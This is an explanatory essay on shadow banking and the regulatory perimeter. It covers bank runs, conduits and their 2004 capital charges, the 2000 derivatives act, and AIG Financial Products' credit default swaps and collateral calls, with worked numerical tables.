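# AIG, shadow banking and risk outside the regulatory perimeter

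## What the regulatory perimeter is, and how lending works outside banks

The regulatory perimeter separates the firms and activities that a financial supervisor has legal power over from those it does not. Banks are inside it and face prudential supervision, which means that officials monitor their capital, ready cash and risk-taking so that they can keep paying what they owe. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, large mortgage risks built up in firms and contracts that bank supervisors did not oversee, or oversaw weakly. One of those firms was the insurer American International Group (AIG), which the US government had to rescue in September 2008. How much of the damage began outside the perimeter is still disputed. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) put highly regulated institutions at the heart of the crisis, and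 so rejected the popular proposal to extend existing rules to more firms. The question of whom to regulate now arises for artificial intelligence too, where new laws cover some developers and not others.

### Why states supervise banks

Banks use short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but a mortgage is repaid over decades, and a bank that has to sell one quickly gets less than it is worth. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) uses a small example to show why people want this arrangement and why it is fragile. A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests the money in an asset that returns 1 per unit if cashed in early and 2 if held. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about 1.81 to anyone who waits. Twenty-five people need their money early. The bank cashes in 32 units to pay them, the other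 68 double to 136, and the 75 depositors who waited get their 1.81 each. In effect, the depositors have insured one another against needing cash early.

If the patient depositors come to expect that everyone will withdraw, each of them does best to withdraw too. Paying 1.28 to 79 people would take 101.12, which is more than the bank has, so anyone who waits gets nothing. The bank then fails even though nothing was wrong with its investments. In Diamond's example, patient depositors switch to withdrawing once they expect about 57 of the 100 depositors to withdraw. A newspaper story can trigger a run even if many readers know it is false, because they may still expect others to act on it.

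Diamond's bank has no owners with money at stake. In a real bank, the owners' stake, called capital, absorbs losses before the bank's lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans, 92 of short-term debt and 8 of capital, and a rushed sale of its loans brings in 80 cents on the dollar.

| Cash demanded | Loans sold | Loss on the sale | Loans left | Debt left | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
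| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 32 | 40 | 8 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 48 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 44 | −4 |

No borrower has missed a payment in any of these rows. The bank only lacked cash at the start, but by the last row it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Lenders who can foresee this have a strong reason to withdraw their money early. If the loans had sold for 92 cents or more, the bank could have paid everyone and a run would have been pointless. With 20 of capital instead of 8, it could have paid everyone even at 80 cents. So capital protects against runs as well as bad loans, but only down to a certain sale price.

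Governments intervene at several points in this sequence. Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw, since they get paid whether or not the bank survives. A central bank can lend against the bank's loans so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. Central bank funding of 32 then replaces the 32 of withdrawn deposits, and capital stays at 8. Governments do this for banks because, as Brunnermeier and colleagues point out, the failure of a car maker or a laundry tends to help its competitors, while a failed bank weakens the banks that dealt with it and raises doubts about any that look similar.

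These protections also encourage risk-taking, a problem known as moral hazard. A bank with fully insured deposits can always attract more money by offering slightly higher interest, however reckless it is. The usual answer is minimum capital rules, which make the owners' money absorb losses before the insurance fund's and give supervisors a trigger for stepping in early. But these rules can backfire. At the conference where Brunnermeier and colleagues presented their report, Mark Carey of the Federal Reserve put the US minimum ratio at 8 percent and the threshold for a "well-capitalized" bank at 10 percent, and said that markets had come to treat the 10 percent threshold as the signal to run.

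### The same balance sheet outside a bank

A finance company could hold the same 100 of loans with 8 of capital and borrow the other 92 by selling commercial paper, short-term IOUs that large investors buy and normally renew every few weeks or months. The arithmetic in the table would be the same. Investors who want their money back can decline to renew. They have no insurance that would give them a reason to stay, and no central bank has promised to lend to the company. *The Regulation of Private Money* (Gorton, 2019) argues that all forms of short-term debt are prone to runs, including bank deposits, the most familiar form.

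Shadow banking is lending outside banks that relies on short-term, run-prone debt, without deposit insurance or assured central bank loans. *Shadow banking* (Adrian, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2013) defines it by what the firms do, which is to turn short-term borrowing into long-term lending, hard-to-sell assets into claims that holders can cash quickly, and risky loans into securities that look safer, all without explicit public support. "Nonbank" is a broader term for any financial firm that is not a deposit-taking bank, such as an insurer, a fund or a finance company, and many nonbanks have little run-prone debt. The most bank-like part of the nonbank sector reached $76.3 trillion in 2024, according to Financial Stability Board figures reported in American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024*.

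Adrian and Ashcraft (2012), in *Shadow Banking*, found that much of the lending described as "outside banks" is intertwined with regulated banks and insurers. One example is the conduit, a company that a bank sets up to hold long-term assets. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper, usually with the bank's guarantee. The loans are no longer on the bank's books, but under the guarantee the bank has to find the cash if investors stop buying the paper. Arranging the same economic risk in a legal form or place where the rules are lighter is called regulatory arbitrage.

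### Slices, swaps and loans against securities

Securitization means pooling loans and selling claims on their payments to investors. For example, a lender sells $100 million of mortgages to a company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for the mortgages by selling securities that pass on whatever the homeowners pay. The lender can then lend the cash again. If defaults cost the pool $3 million, the investors bear the loss.

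The securities usually come in slices, called tranches, that bear losses in order, starting with the bottom one. A pool of 100 might be divided into a bottom slice of 5, a middle slice of 15 and a top slice of 80. A loss of 12 would wipe out the bottom slice and take 7 from the middle one. The top slice would lose nothing until losses exceeded 20.

*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats this process with securities, often the riskier slices of mortgage pools. A multi-sector CDO holds a mix of securities, which before 2008 were largely mortgage-related. Suppose one holds middle slices worth 100 in total from many pools like the one above. It has issued a bottom slice of 20, then a slice of 20 rated AAA (the highest grade that rating agencies give), then a super-senior slice of 60 that loses money last. If one pool in ten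 loses 12, the CDO loses less than 5, and its bottom slice absorbs the loss. If every pool loses 12, each middle slice loses 7 of its 15 and the CDO loses 47 of its 100, which wipes out both lower slices and takes about 7 from the super-senior slice. If every pool loses 20, the CDO loses everything, although the top slices of the original pools lose nothing. The super-senior slice is very safe as long as mortgages in different places do not go bad together.

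In a credit default swap, a seller promises, for a fee, to cover the buyer's loss if a debt defaults. A bank holding $100 million of a super-senior slice might pay $100,000 a year for this. If the slice later loses $7 million, the seller pays $7 million. The seller can get into trouble much sooner through a collateral call, a demand for cash because its side of the contract has lost value. Even before any default, if the market price of the slice drops from 100 to 90, the buyer may be entitled to $10 million immediately, equal to a hundred years of fees.

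Repo is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. A dealer sells a bond worth 100 for 95 and promises to buy it back the next day for slightly more than 95. The gap of 5 is the lender's safety margin. If the lender becomes nervous and will lend only 80 against the same bond the next day, the dealer has to find 15 in cash. Richard Herring of the Wharton School told the conference on the report by Brunnermeier and colleagues that repo had grown from 13 percent of the value of federally insured deposits in 1990 to 60 percent in 2007, and that it could disappear as fast as deposits do.

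Securities lending begins with someone who wants to borrow a particular bond. An insurer lends a bond worth 100 and takes 102 in cash as security. It invests the cash at, say, 5 percent, pays the borrower a 4.5 percent rebate and keeps the rest. The borrower can return the bond and reclaim its 102 on demand or at short notice. The insurer can easily repay if it kept the cash in Treasury bills, but if it bought mortgage securities that now sell for 80, it is 22 short. McDonald and Paulson compare the borrowers to uninsured depositors, each anxious to withdraw its cash before the money runs out. AIG lent out its life insurers' bonds in this way and also sold credit default swaps on multi-sector CDOs, and both businesses helped to bring it down.

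### Goodhart's boundary problem

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics and formerly of the Bank of England, argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that regulation which "actually bites" penalises firms inside the regulatory perimeter relative to those just outside it. He and his co-authors set out the argument at length in an appendix to the 2009 report.

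The cycle starts because lending is more profitable where capital rules are looser. Suppose that 100 of loans earns 1 a year after costs. Owners who must put up 8 of capital make 12.5 percent on their money, while owners of a finance company that needs only 4 make close to 25 percent (a little less, since they pay interest on the extra debt). Business moves to the finance company, and banks open affiliates outside the boundary to get their share, which is how Brunnermeier and colleagues explain the conduits. In a panic, the flow reverses. Creditors move their money from the unprotected firms to the protected ones, which forces the unprotected firms into the kind of sale that the table describes. Brunnermeier and colleagues think a boundary with tighter rules on one side "almost guarantees" this cycle, and they concede that their own proposal, capital rules that tighten in a boom, would also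 set it off. Regulating nobody or regulating everybody would remove the boundary, but they thought the first politically unacceptable and the second incompatible with a market economy. Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border Problems*, add the border between states with different laws, which a firm can cross without changing its business.

The argument holds only if the rule constrains banks. Brunnermeier and colleagues remark that large banks rather liked Basel II, then the international capital standard, because it did not hold them back in a boom. Such a rule gives banks no reason to move business outside the perimeter, so if lending there grows anyway, something else must be causing it. The product outside must also be a close substitute for the one inside. A fund that people can cash any day competes with a savings account, but a hedge fund stake with a high minimum and a lock-up period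 hardly does. Brunnermeier and colleagues would therefore put the boundary where few customers would switch. Finally, firms must be able to cross the boundary. Parliament could forbid banks to own or lend to unregulated affiliates, but Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, since a foreign bank could supply the credit or hedge funds could jointly set up a lender.

Lending can move outside the regulatory perimeter however it is funded, but the risk comes back inside only if investors can withdraw their money at short notice. A lender whose investors have committed their cash for ten years can lose all of it but cannot suffer a run.

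Business moving outside the regulatory perimeter is not always a failure of regulation. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the huge London office project, British supervisors were relieved that British banks had not. The important question is whether the firms that take on the business can fail without bringing down others, and the authors would have supervisors regulate those that cannot. Since 2010, US law has allowed the Financial Stability Oversight Council to put a named nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision, a decision called designation. Any size limit creates another boundary, and firms cluster just below it. The authors mostly welcome that because small firms can be left to fail, though they admit that many small firms behaving alike can do as much damage as a large one. These arguments rest on incentives and a handful of episodes, and they do not show how much business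 a given rule will move.

### Three situations that look alike

Supervisors may fail to stop a risk for different reasons, the simplest being that none of them has power over it. In the early 1970s, British "fringe banks" operated outside the framework of controls and financed much of the country's property lending with money from the wholesale market. When property prices collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too, and the Bank of England organised a "lifeboat" to rescue the better ones. In response, the Banking Act of 1979 extended the regulatory perimeter to all banks.

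In other cases a supervisor has the power to act but does not use it. The banks that backed the conduits of 2007 were already supervised, yet many of their supervisors, Brunnermeier and colleagues write, "appeared to have been taken largely unawares" by how much the banks relied on these vehicles. They add that this reliance should not have surprised anyone, since working out how firms avoid a rule is part of a supervisor's job. A wider perimeter does little for this problem, because the officials needed to look harder at firms they could already examine.

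Power can also be split among several authorities, so that none of them sees the whole. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe this across borders, where laws are national but firms are global. They expected gaps and overlaps to persist because governments would not give real authority to an international body. The same split can occur within one country and one company. State regulators supervised AIG's life insurers, but the insurers lent out bonds through a separate AIG subsidiary that was not an insurer, as McDonald and Paulson describe. Deciding which of these situations a case belongs to requires knowing what the statutes allowed, what the officials who held the power knew, and how they used it.

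## 1970s to 2004: how credit and derivatives moved beyond bank supervision

From 1933 until the 1980s, a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation Q capped the interest that US banks could pay on deposits. The caps mattered little while market rates were low, but in the 1970s inflation pushed market rates far above them. A saver with $2,000 could not buy a Treasury bill instead, because the smallest one cost $10,000. Money market funds, which appeared in the early 1970s, gave small savers a way around the cap. A fund pools its customers' money, buys Treasury bills, commercial paper and other short-term debt, and passes on the interest. It keeps the price of a share at $1 and pays out on any business day, so a share works much like a bank deposit, but without deposit insurance.

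Finance companies sold some of the commercial paper that the funds bought. Adrian and colleagues note that these companies had long served people and firms that banks turned away, such as low-rated airlines and credit card customers with poor credit records. Some finance companies belonged to manufacturers and existed to lend to the manufacturers' customers.

The technique of turning mortgages into securities came from the government. Ginnie Mae, a federal agency, issued the first securities that passed homeowners' payments on to investors in 1970. Freddie Mac, a company Congress had created to support the mortgage market, followed in 1971. Investors in these securities did not bear the risk of default. Over the next thirty years, banks and securities dealers applied the same technique to loans without government backing.

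Money market funds could also lend cash overnight through repo, but they risked losing access to it if the borrower went bankrupt. An automatic stay normally stops a bankrupt American company's creditors from selling its property until the court allows it. A fund that had lent $95 against a bond worth $100 might then wait months for its money, while its own customers could withdraw theirs on any day. After a court applied the stay to the repos of Lombard-Wall, a securities dealer that failed in 1982, Congress exempted repo on Treasury bonds and some other safe securities in 1984. It extended the exemption to mortgage securities in 2005. An exempt lender can sell the bond at once, which makes repo safer for each lender but also means that many lenders may sell the same kind of bond on the same day.

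### The capital a conduit saved

Conduits connected money market funds to the banks. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, compiled data on nearly all conduits from 2001 to 2009. Most conduits bought assets maturing in three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper that matured within 30 days. The main buyers of this paper were money market funds, which could legally hold only highly rated paper. A conduit could get a high rating for its paper if a strong bank guaranteed it.

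The guarantee came in several forms. A credit guarantee required the bank to pay off maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets, while a liquidity guarantee required it to pay only if the assets were not in default. US supervisors treated a credit guarantee like a loan on the bank's own books, but they required no capital for a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, on the theory that it covered cash shortages but not credit losses.

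In practice, a liquidity guarantee also covered credit losses. The contracts usually defined default as a rating below investment grade or a delinquency rate above some threshold, and both change slowly. The paper typically had about 28 days left until maturity, so an investor who heard bad news could wait and collect in full from the bank long before the assets met the definition of default.

In 2004 US supervisors revised the capital charge. The final rule, published in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), multiplies a guarantee by a "conversion factor" to get the equivalent amount of lending. A risk weight then adjusts for the type of asset, and the bank needs capital of 8 percent of the result. Ordinary loans carry a weight of 100 percent, while AAA-rated asset-backed securities carry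 20 percent. For $1 billion of assets, the capital comes to:

| How the bank is exposed | Conversion factor | Capital, ordinary loans | Capital, AAA securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets on its own balance sheet | none needed | $80 million | $16 million |
| Credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million | $16 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, over one year | 50% | $40 million | $8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, one year or less, before the rule | 0% | $0 | $0 |
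| The same, as supervisors proposed in 2003 | 20% | $16 million | $3.2 million |
| The same, from September 30, 2004 | 10% | $8 million | $1.6 million |

In practice, banks needed somewhat more capital than this for a conduit, because they usually also gave a credit guarantee on a small part of the assets. In the rule's example, the credit guarantee covers losses of up to 10 percent of the assets. On $1 billion of ordinary loans, the bank would need $8 million of capital for the credit guarantee and $7.2 million for the liquidity guarantee on the other $900 million. The total of $15.2 million is still less than a fifth of what the bank would have needed to hold the loans on its balance sheet.

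### Why supervisors allowed it

The energy company Enron, which failed in 2001, had hidden debts in vehicles built much like conduits. US accounting standard-setters responded with a rule that required many banks to bring their conduits back onto their balance sheets. The rule would have raised the capital charge on ordinary loans in a conduit from nothing to the full 8 percent, but bank supervisors intervened to prevent this. The Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced on July 20 that banks could permanently exclude conduit assets from their risk-based capital calculations and would instead face the 10 percent factor on short-term guarantees.

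The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the other agencies argued that a bank's risk was usually limited to the guarantees it had given, and that past losses on these were low. But they also wrote that a bank might have to buy a conduit's assets "at the first sign of deterioration" in their credit quality, and that the old charge of zero did not reflect this. They had proposed a factor of 20 percent. Seven of the 13 letters they received called it too high, and one warned that it would put US banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks and nonbanks. According to American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*, the industry had been pushing for 7 percent. The agencies settled on 10, which they said was closer to the capital that banks themselves set aside for these guarantees.

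Banks also had to pass a simpler test, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. Supervisors refused to exempt conduits from it. Most large US banks got around this by selling "expected loss notes", whose buyers agreed to take the small loss that past default rates implied. Under the accounting rules, this was enough to move a conduit off the balance sheet again. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that the notes came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets, so for every $1 billion of assets, the buyers took the first $1 million of losses and the bank kept the rest. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper this way and left less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

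All of this happened inside the regulatory perimeter, since the supervisors had full power to set the capital charge on the banks' guarantees.

### Who used conduits, and who bore the losses

Commercial paper issued by conduits was flat from late 2001, when the accounting review began, until late 2004. It then grew quickly, reaching $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper rose from $500 billion to $900 billion over the same period. Acharya and colleagues read this as a response to the capital rules. The timing fits, but the 2004 rule raised the capital charge from zero, so it could only have encouraged growth by ending the threat of a much higher charge. Mortgage lending was also booming in those years.

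Comparisons between banks are more convincing. Among 126 large US and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more liquidity-guaranteed paper. A bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation higher had about 40 percent less of this paper than the average. Acharya and colleagues found no reliable link with the capital ratio that supervisors used, and their explanation is that banks used conduits to make that ratio look better. The same explanation could be given for almost any weak result. Paper with credit guarantees is a better test because it exposed banks to nearly the same risk but saved no capital, and banks with less equity did not sponsor more of it. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

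Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks earned about 0.1 percent a year on conduit assets, or $1 million on $1 billion. If equity cost a bank 5 percentage points more than debt, holding $80 million of equity against that $1 billion would have cost an extra $4 million a year, so the conduit would have lost money. Holding $8 million would have cost an extra $400,000.

When investors stopped renewing the paper in August 2007, the losses went mostly to the banks. Acharya and colleagues followed all the paper outstanding that July until the end of 2008:

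| Type of guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that defaulted by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Extendible notes let the conduit postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, so the assets had more time to default before investors were repaid. A structured investment vehicle was a conduit that also sold longer-term notes without a guarantee. Investors were repaid in full on 97.5 percent of their paper. If conduit assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. These dollar figures are rough because Acharya and colleagues had no data on actual loss rates. The split between banks and investors is more reliable because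 it follows from which conduits defaulted, although emergency lending by the Federal Reserve in late 2008 also helped to keep the market going.

Some banks had guaranteed more than they could absorb. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of commercial paper outstanding, about as much as the bank's core capital of $91 billion. The conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion outstanding, compared with core capital of $31 billion.

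### The derivatives act of 2000

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and credit default swaps are one kind. In 1974 Congress gave a new agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), exclusive jurisdiction over most of them and required them to trade on regulated exchanges. On an exchange, traders pay their losses daily, and a clearing house guarantees each contract if one side defaults. In the 1980s banks and securities firms began to sell similar contracts privately, or "over the counter", which left each side dependent on the other's ability to pay. For instance, a company with floating-rate debt could agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a floating one.

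*The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003), a history for the Congressional Research Service, explains how this market grew without a regulator. The CFTC did not claim authority over it because the main dealers were not the futures brokers it oversaw. Bank supervisors took a relaxed view, perhaps because banks needed the income after heavy losses on other lending. Securities firms tended to put the business in affiliates over which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had very little authority. By June 1999 over-the-counter contracts covered $81.4 trillion of underlying debt and other assets, a figure that greatly overstates the money at risk. For example, the two sides of an interest rate swap on $100 million never exchange that sum. If the fixed and floating rates differ by one percentage point, one side pays the other only $1 million over a year.

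Dealers worried mainly that a court might decide a swap was really a futures contract traded illegally off an exchange, which would make it unenforceable. The CFTC issued an exemption in 1989 and revised it in 1993, on four conditions. Only large institutions and wealthy individuals could take part, the two sides had to negotiate terms individually, each had to consider the other's creditworthiness, and no exchange for swaps could exist. By 2000, Jickling writes, the market met only the first condition, since many swaps had become standardised and dealers had set up or proposed exchanges and clearing houses. In 1998 Brooksley Born, then head of the CFTC, raised the possibility of regulating swaps. A year later, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC jointly recommended excluding swaps between large parties from the law altogether.

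Congress largely followed that advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on December 21, 2000. It removed most financial derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also barred the SEC from requiring registration or routine reporting of swaps based on securities, though the SEC could still pursue fraud. Mitchell's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* lists legal certainty among the act's results and notes that the act also amended banking and bankruptcy law.

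The act also overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses common around 1900 where customers bet on share prices without anyone buying a share. A credit default swap can look similar because the buyer need not own the debt it covers, and a losing party might have asked a state court to cancel the contract as an illegal bet. A 1992 federal law had already given some protection to swaps that the CFTC exempted. States' general antifraud laws still applied. The override did not mention insurance law, so each state could still decide whether a credit default swap counted as insurance.

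The act took away powers that federal regulators had hardly used. Its main effect was to prevent a later CFTC from deciding to regulate swaps without new legislation. Banks that dealt in swaps remained under prudential supervision, but a nonbank could sell credit protection without any derivatives regulator setting its capital requirements or checking how it would pay.

### How large the system was

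Adrian and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the gross liabilities of the US shadow banking system had reached nearly $22 trillion by June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The shadow banking total is the sum of mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities, the debts of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar government-sponsored companies, and short-term funding without deposit insurance, such as repo, commercial paper and money market fund shares.

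The same loan can appear in this total several times. Suppose a lender turns $100 of mortgages into securities. A conduit issues $100 of commercial paper to buy the securities, and a money market fund buys the paper with $100 from its customers. The homeowners have borrowed $100, but the securities, the paper and the fund shares add $300 to the gross total. Adrian and colleagues found that low-quality mortgages often passed through seven or more steps between borrower and saver, while credit card and car loans usually took three, so the riskiest lending tended to be counted most often. They also calculated a smaller net figure that removes the short-term funding of asset-backed securities, though they call both measures imperfect.

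Because banks and insurers held or guaranteed many of the securities, Adrian and colleagues classified types of funding rather than sorting firms into shadow banks and others.

A narrower count includes only some of the debt most prone to runs. Acharya and colleagues put conduits at $1.3 trillion in July 2007, securities lending at $0.6 trillion, repo borrowing by securities dealers at $2.5 trillion and financial companies' commercial paper at $0.8 trillion. These add up to $5.2 trillion, which excludes money market funds and includes some overlap between categories.

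### Avoiding rules and meeting demand

Bank-sponsored conduits with liquidity guarantees are the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage. Their $844 billion of paper was less than 4 percent of the gross total and about 16 percent of the narrower one. Rule avoidance played a smaller part elsewhere. Money market funds began as a way around the caps on deposit rates, but they kept growing long after Congress phased the caps out in 1986. Finance companies knew how to lend to customers whom banks did not want. Adrian and colleagues argue that such specialists would have had an advantage even without lighter rules. They also argue that some vehicles could hold highly rated securities more cheaply and with less borrowing than banks could, because bank shareholders expected high returns. Congress itself gave repo lenders their protection in bankruptcy.

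Large cash investors also wanted more safety than banks could offer on big deposits. Before the crisis, deposit insurance covered $100,000 per depositor at each bank. A company that deposited $500 million at one bank for a month would have had 0.02 percent of it insured and been an ordinary creditor for the rest. A repo backed by Treasury bonds was safer, and a money market fund at least spread the risk. Adrian and colleagues expected these pools of cash to keep forming outside banks however capital rules changed.

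A bank could have met this demand without a conduit by selling its own commercial paper to the same investors and keeping the loans on its balance sheet. The investors would have relied on the same bank for repayment, but the bank would have needed ten times as much capital under the 2004 rule.

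## 1998 to 2005: AIG Financial Products sells protection on mortgage securities

Besides using conduits, a bank could hold less capital against its loans by buying a credit default swap from AIG Financial Products (AIGFP), a derivatives dealer that AIG owned. AIGFP had offices in Connecticut, London and Paris, among other places, and employed a little over 400 people at its peak. It dealt mainly in contracts on interest rates, currencies, commodities and shares. It entered its first credit default swap in 1998, in a deal with JP Morgan, and by the end of 2007 it had promised to cover losses on $527 billion of debt.

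### An insurer's credit rating in place of capital

Buyers of protection relied on AIGFP's ability to cover their losses. AIG fully guaranteed everything AIGFP owed, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated AIG AAA since 1983, so buyers could treat the unit as an AAA company. Only four other financial companies, including Toyota's finance arm, had S&P's top rating in 2005, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's report on the bailout, *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). The U.S. Treasury later pointed out that AIG's rating rested on the strength of its insurance subsidiaries, which did not sell the swaps.

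AIGFP was not a bank, and neither a supervisor nor AIG itself set a capital requirement for it. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that AIG set aside no capital when it booked the swaps on CDOs, because it thought the chance of paying out was remote. With no capital tied up, almost any fee looked like profit, and the panel thinks this led AIGFP to charge too little and sell too much. But bank rules would not have forced much restraint. A US bank needed $16 million of capital for every $1 billion of AAA securities it guaranteed. At that rate, AIGFP would have needed about $1.2 billion for the $78 billion of multi-sector CDOs it covered.

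McDonald and Paulson break down the $527 billion using AIG's annual report for 2007. The share of losses comes from the Congressional Oversight Panel.

| Debt covered | Amount, end of 2007 | Share of losses on the swaps, 2007 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans, for capital relief | $230 billion | about 1%, together with the next row |
| Prime residential mortgages, for capital relief | $149 billion | see above |
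| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion | less than 10% |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | more than 90% |

These were losses in estimated market value, and almost none resulted from defaults. The losses came from 125 of AIGFP's roughly 44,000 contracts.

### Capital relief for European banks

AIG wrote that buyers used $379 billion of the swaps for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". Most of these buyers were European banks, which then followed Basel I, the 1988 international capital standard. The Congressional Oversight Panel illustrates the deals with the example of a bank that has $1 billion of loans and must hold 8 percent of that, or $80 million, as capital. The bank splits the losses on the loans so that a junior slice absorbs the first $80 million and AIG covers the next $920 million.

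Suppose that outside investors take the junior slice. The bank now depends on AIG to pay for losses above $80 million, and Basel I let it use the risk weight of the company giving the protection in place of the borrowers' weight. For banks in rich countries, that weight was 20 percent. The capital requirement becomes:

$920 million × 20% × 8% = $14.7 million

The bank has freed about $65 million of capital, enough to support another $816 million of ordinary loans. If equity costs 5 percentage points a year more than debt, the bank saves about $3.3 million a year, and it gains as long as the whole arrangement costs less than that. Residential mortgages already had a risk weight of 50 percent, so a mortgage pool of the same size would have freed only about $25 million.

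The 20 percent risk weight applied to banks, while AIGFP, as an ordinary company, had a weight of 100 percent. It therefore sold these swaps through Banque AIG, a subsidiary with a French banking licence, which passed all the risk to AIGFP through matching contracts. The buyers' supervisors let them hold less capital because a bank had promised to pay, but a nonbank with no capital requirement bore the losses. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called the business "balance sheet rental".

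These swaps did AIG little harm. McDonald and Paulson report that the swaps lost $379 million in market value in 2008, or 0.1 percent of the debt covered. AIG had posted less than $500 million of collateral on them when the government stepped in. The loans were sounder than those in the mortgage CDOs, and the contracts may also have been less demanding. The buyers faced the larger danger. If AIG had gone bankrupt, they could have lost the protection and had to find the missing capital during a panic. This worried officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

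### What AIG's models measured

AIGFP began selling protection on multi-sector CDOs in 2003, according to McDonald and Paulson, or in 2004, according to AIG's lawyers. It covered only super-senior slices. A dealer normally offsets the protection it sells by buying similar protection elsewhere, so it earns a margin whichever way prices move. AIGFP kept the risk, so it would lose money if house prices fell and foreclosures rose, and would earn only its fees if the housing market did well.

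Joseph Cassano, the unit's head, described the approval process to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis (Cassano 2010, *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). By his account, a credit officer at AIGFP first studied each proposed deal. Gary Gorton, an economist working as a consultant, then used an actuarial model to set the attachment point, the level of losses at which AIG would have to start paying. A committee of senior AIG executives had to approve any swap above $250 million. AIGFP reviewed the portfolio every month and ran stress tests every quarter.

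The model estimated losses from default. AIGFP set attachment points high enough for the model to show no loss with 99.85 percent confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. That result depended on mortgages in different regions not defaulting together, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that AIG and others "had believed their own models". Finn (2010), testifying for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that supervised AIG's parent company, said in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the rating agencies and AIG's auditor generally found the assumptions acceptable. Until June 2007 the results showed only a remote chance of loss, even in the worst case.

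How well the model predicted defaults is still in dispute. AIG's first loss from a default on these contracts came in the last quarter of 2008 and was only $15 million. Cassano said in 2010 that the swaps would have produced few losses, if any, if the government had not ended them as part of the rescue. McDonald and Paulson followed the underlying securities until October 2014 and found that some had suffered permanent write-downs. This contradicts AIG's claim that the securities were certain to pay in full, but the write-downs alone do not show how much AIG would have had to pay.

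The model left out the collateral terms that brought AIG down. AIG had not modelled how much collateral it might owe if a slice fell in price, or how much a downgrade of AIG or of the CDO could add. AIGFP did not choose a model for estimating the swaps' market value until September 2007, after buyers had started demanding collateral.

### How much cash a fall in price required

For a typical contract, the calculation was:

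amount due = notional value × (fall in value − threshold), if positive

The notional value is the face amount of debt that the swap covers. The threshold is the fall in value the buyer agrees to tolerate before asking for cash. If a swap covers $1 billion of a super-senior slice with a threshold of 4 percent, AIG owes nothing when the slice loses 3 percent of its value. If the slice loses 10 percent, AIG owes 6 percent of $1 billion, or $60 million. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG and the threshold falls to zero under the contract, the amount due rises to $100 million. AIG must find another $40 million even though the price of the slice has not changed.

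Until the downgrade, the buyer has a $100 million gain on the contract and holds only $60 million in cash. McDonald and Paulson point out that the unpaid $40 million amounts to a loan from the buyer to AIG. AIGFP took no deposits, but AIG might have to repay this loan at short notice, just when a downgrade had made it harder to borrow elsewhere. The buyers had extended this credit because they trusted AIG's rating.

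The terms varied widely. Some contracts required no collateral at all. Those of Goldman Sachs had a threshold of 4 percent as long as AIG's rating stayed in the AA range. Société Générale's was 8 percent, provided that both AIG and the CDO had AA ratings, and it shrank in steps if either rating fell. Royal Bank of Scotland could demand cash for any fall in value. Applying the formula to the notional values and thresholds of December 2007 gives:

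| Buyer | Notional value | Threshold | Due after a 10% fall | Due after a 10% fall with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $17.1 billion | 4% | $1.03 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Société Générale | $18.6 billion | 8% | $0.37 billion | $1.86 billion |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $1.35 billion | 0% | $0.14 billion | $0.14 billion |

The contract that was most lenient at the start could therefore produce the largest increase in a bank's claim after a downgrade. Société Générale's claim would grow fivefold if its threshold disappeared, while Royal Bank of Scotland's would stay the same.

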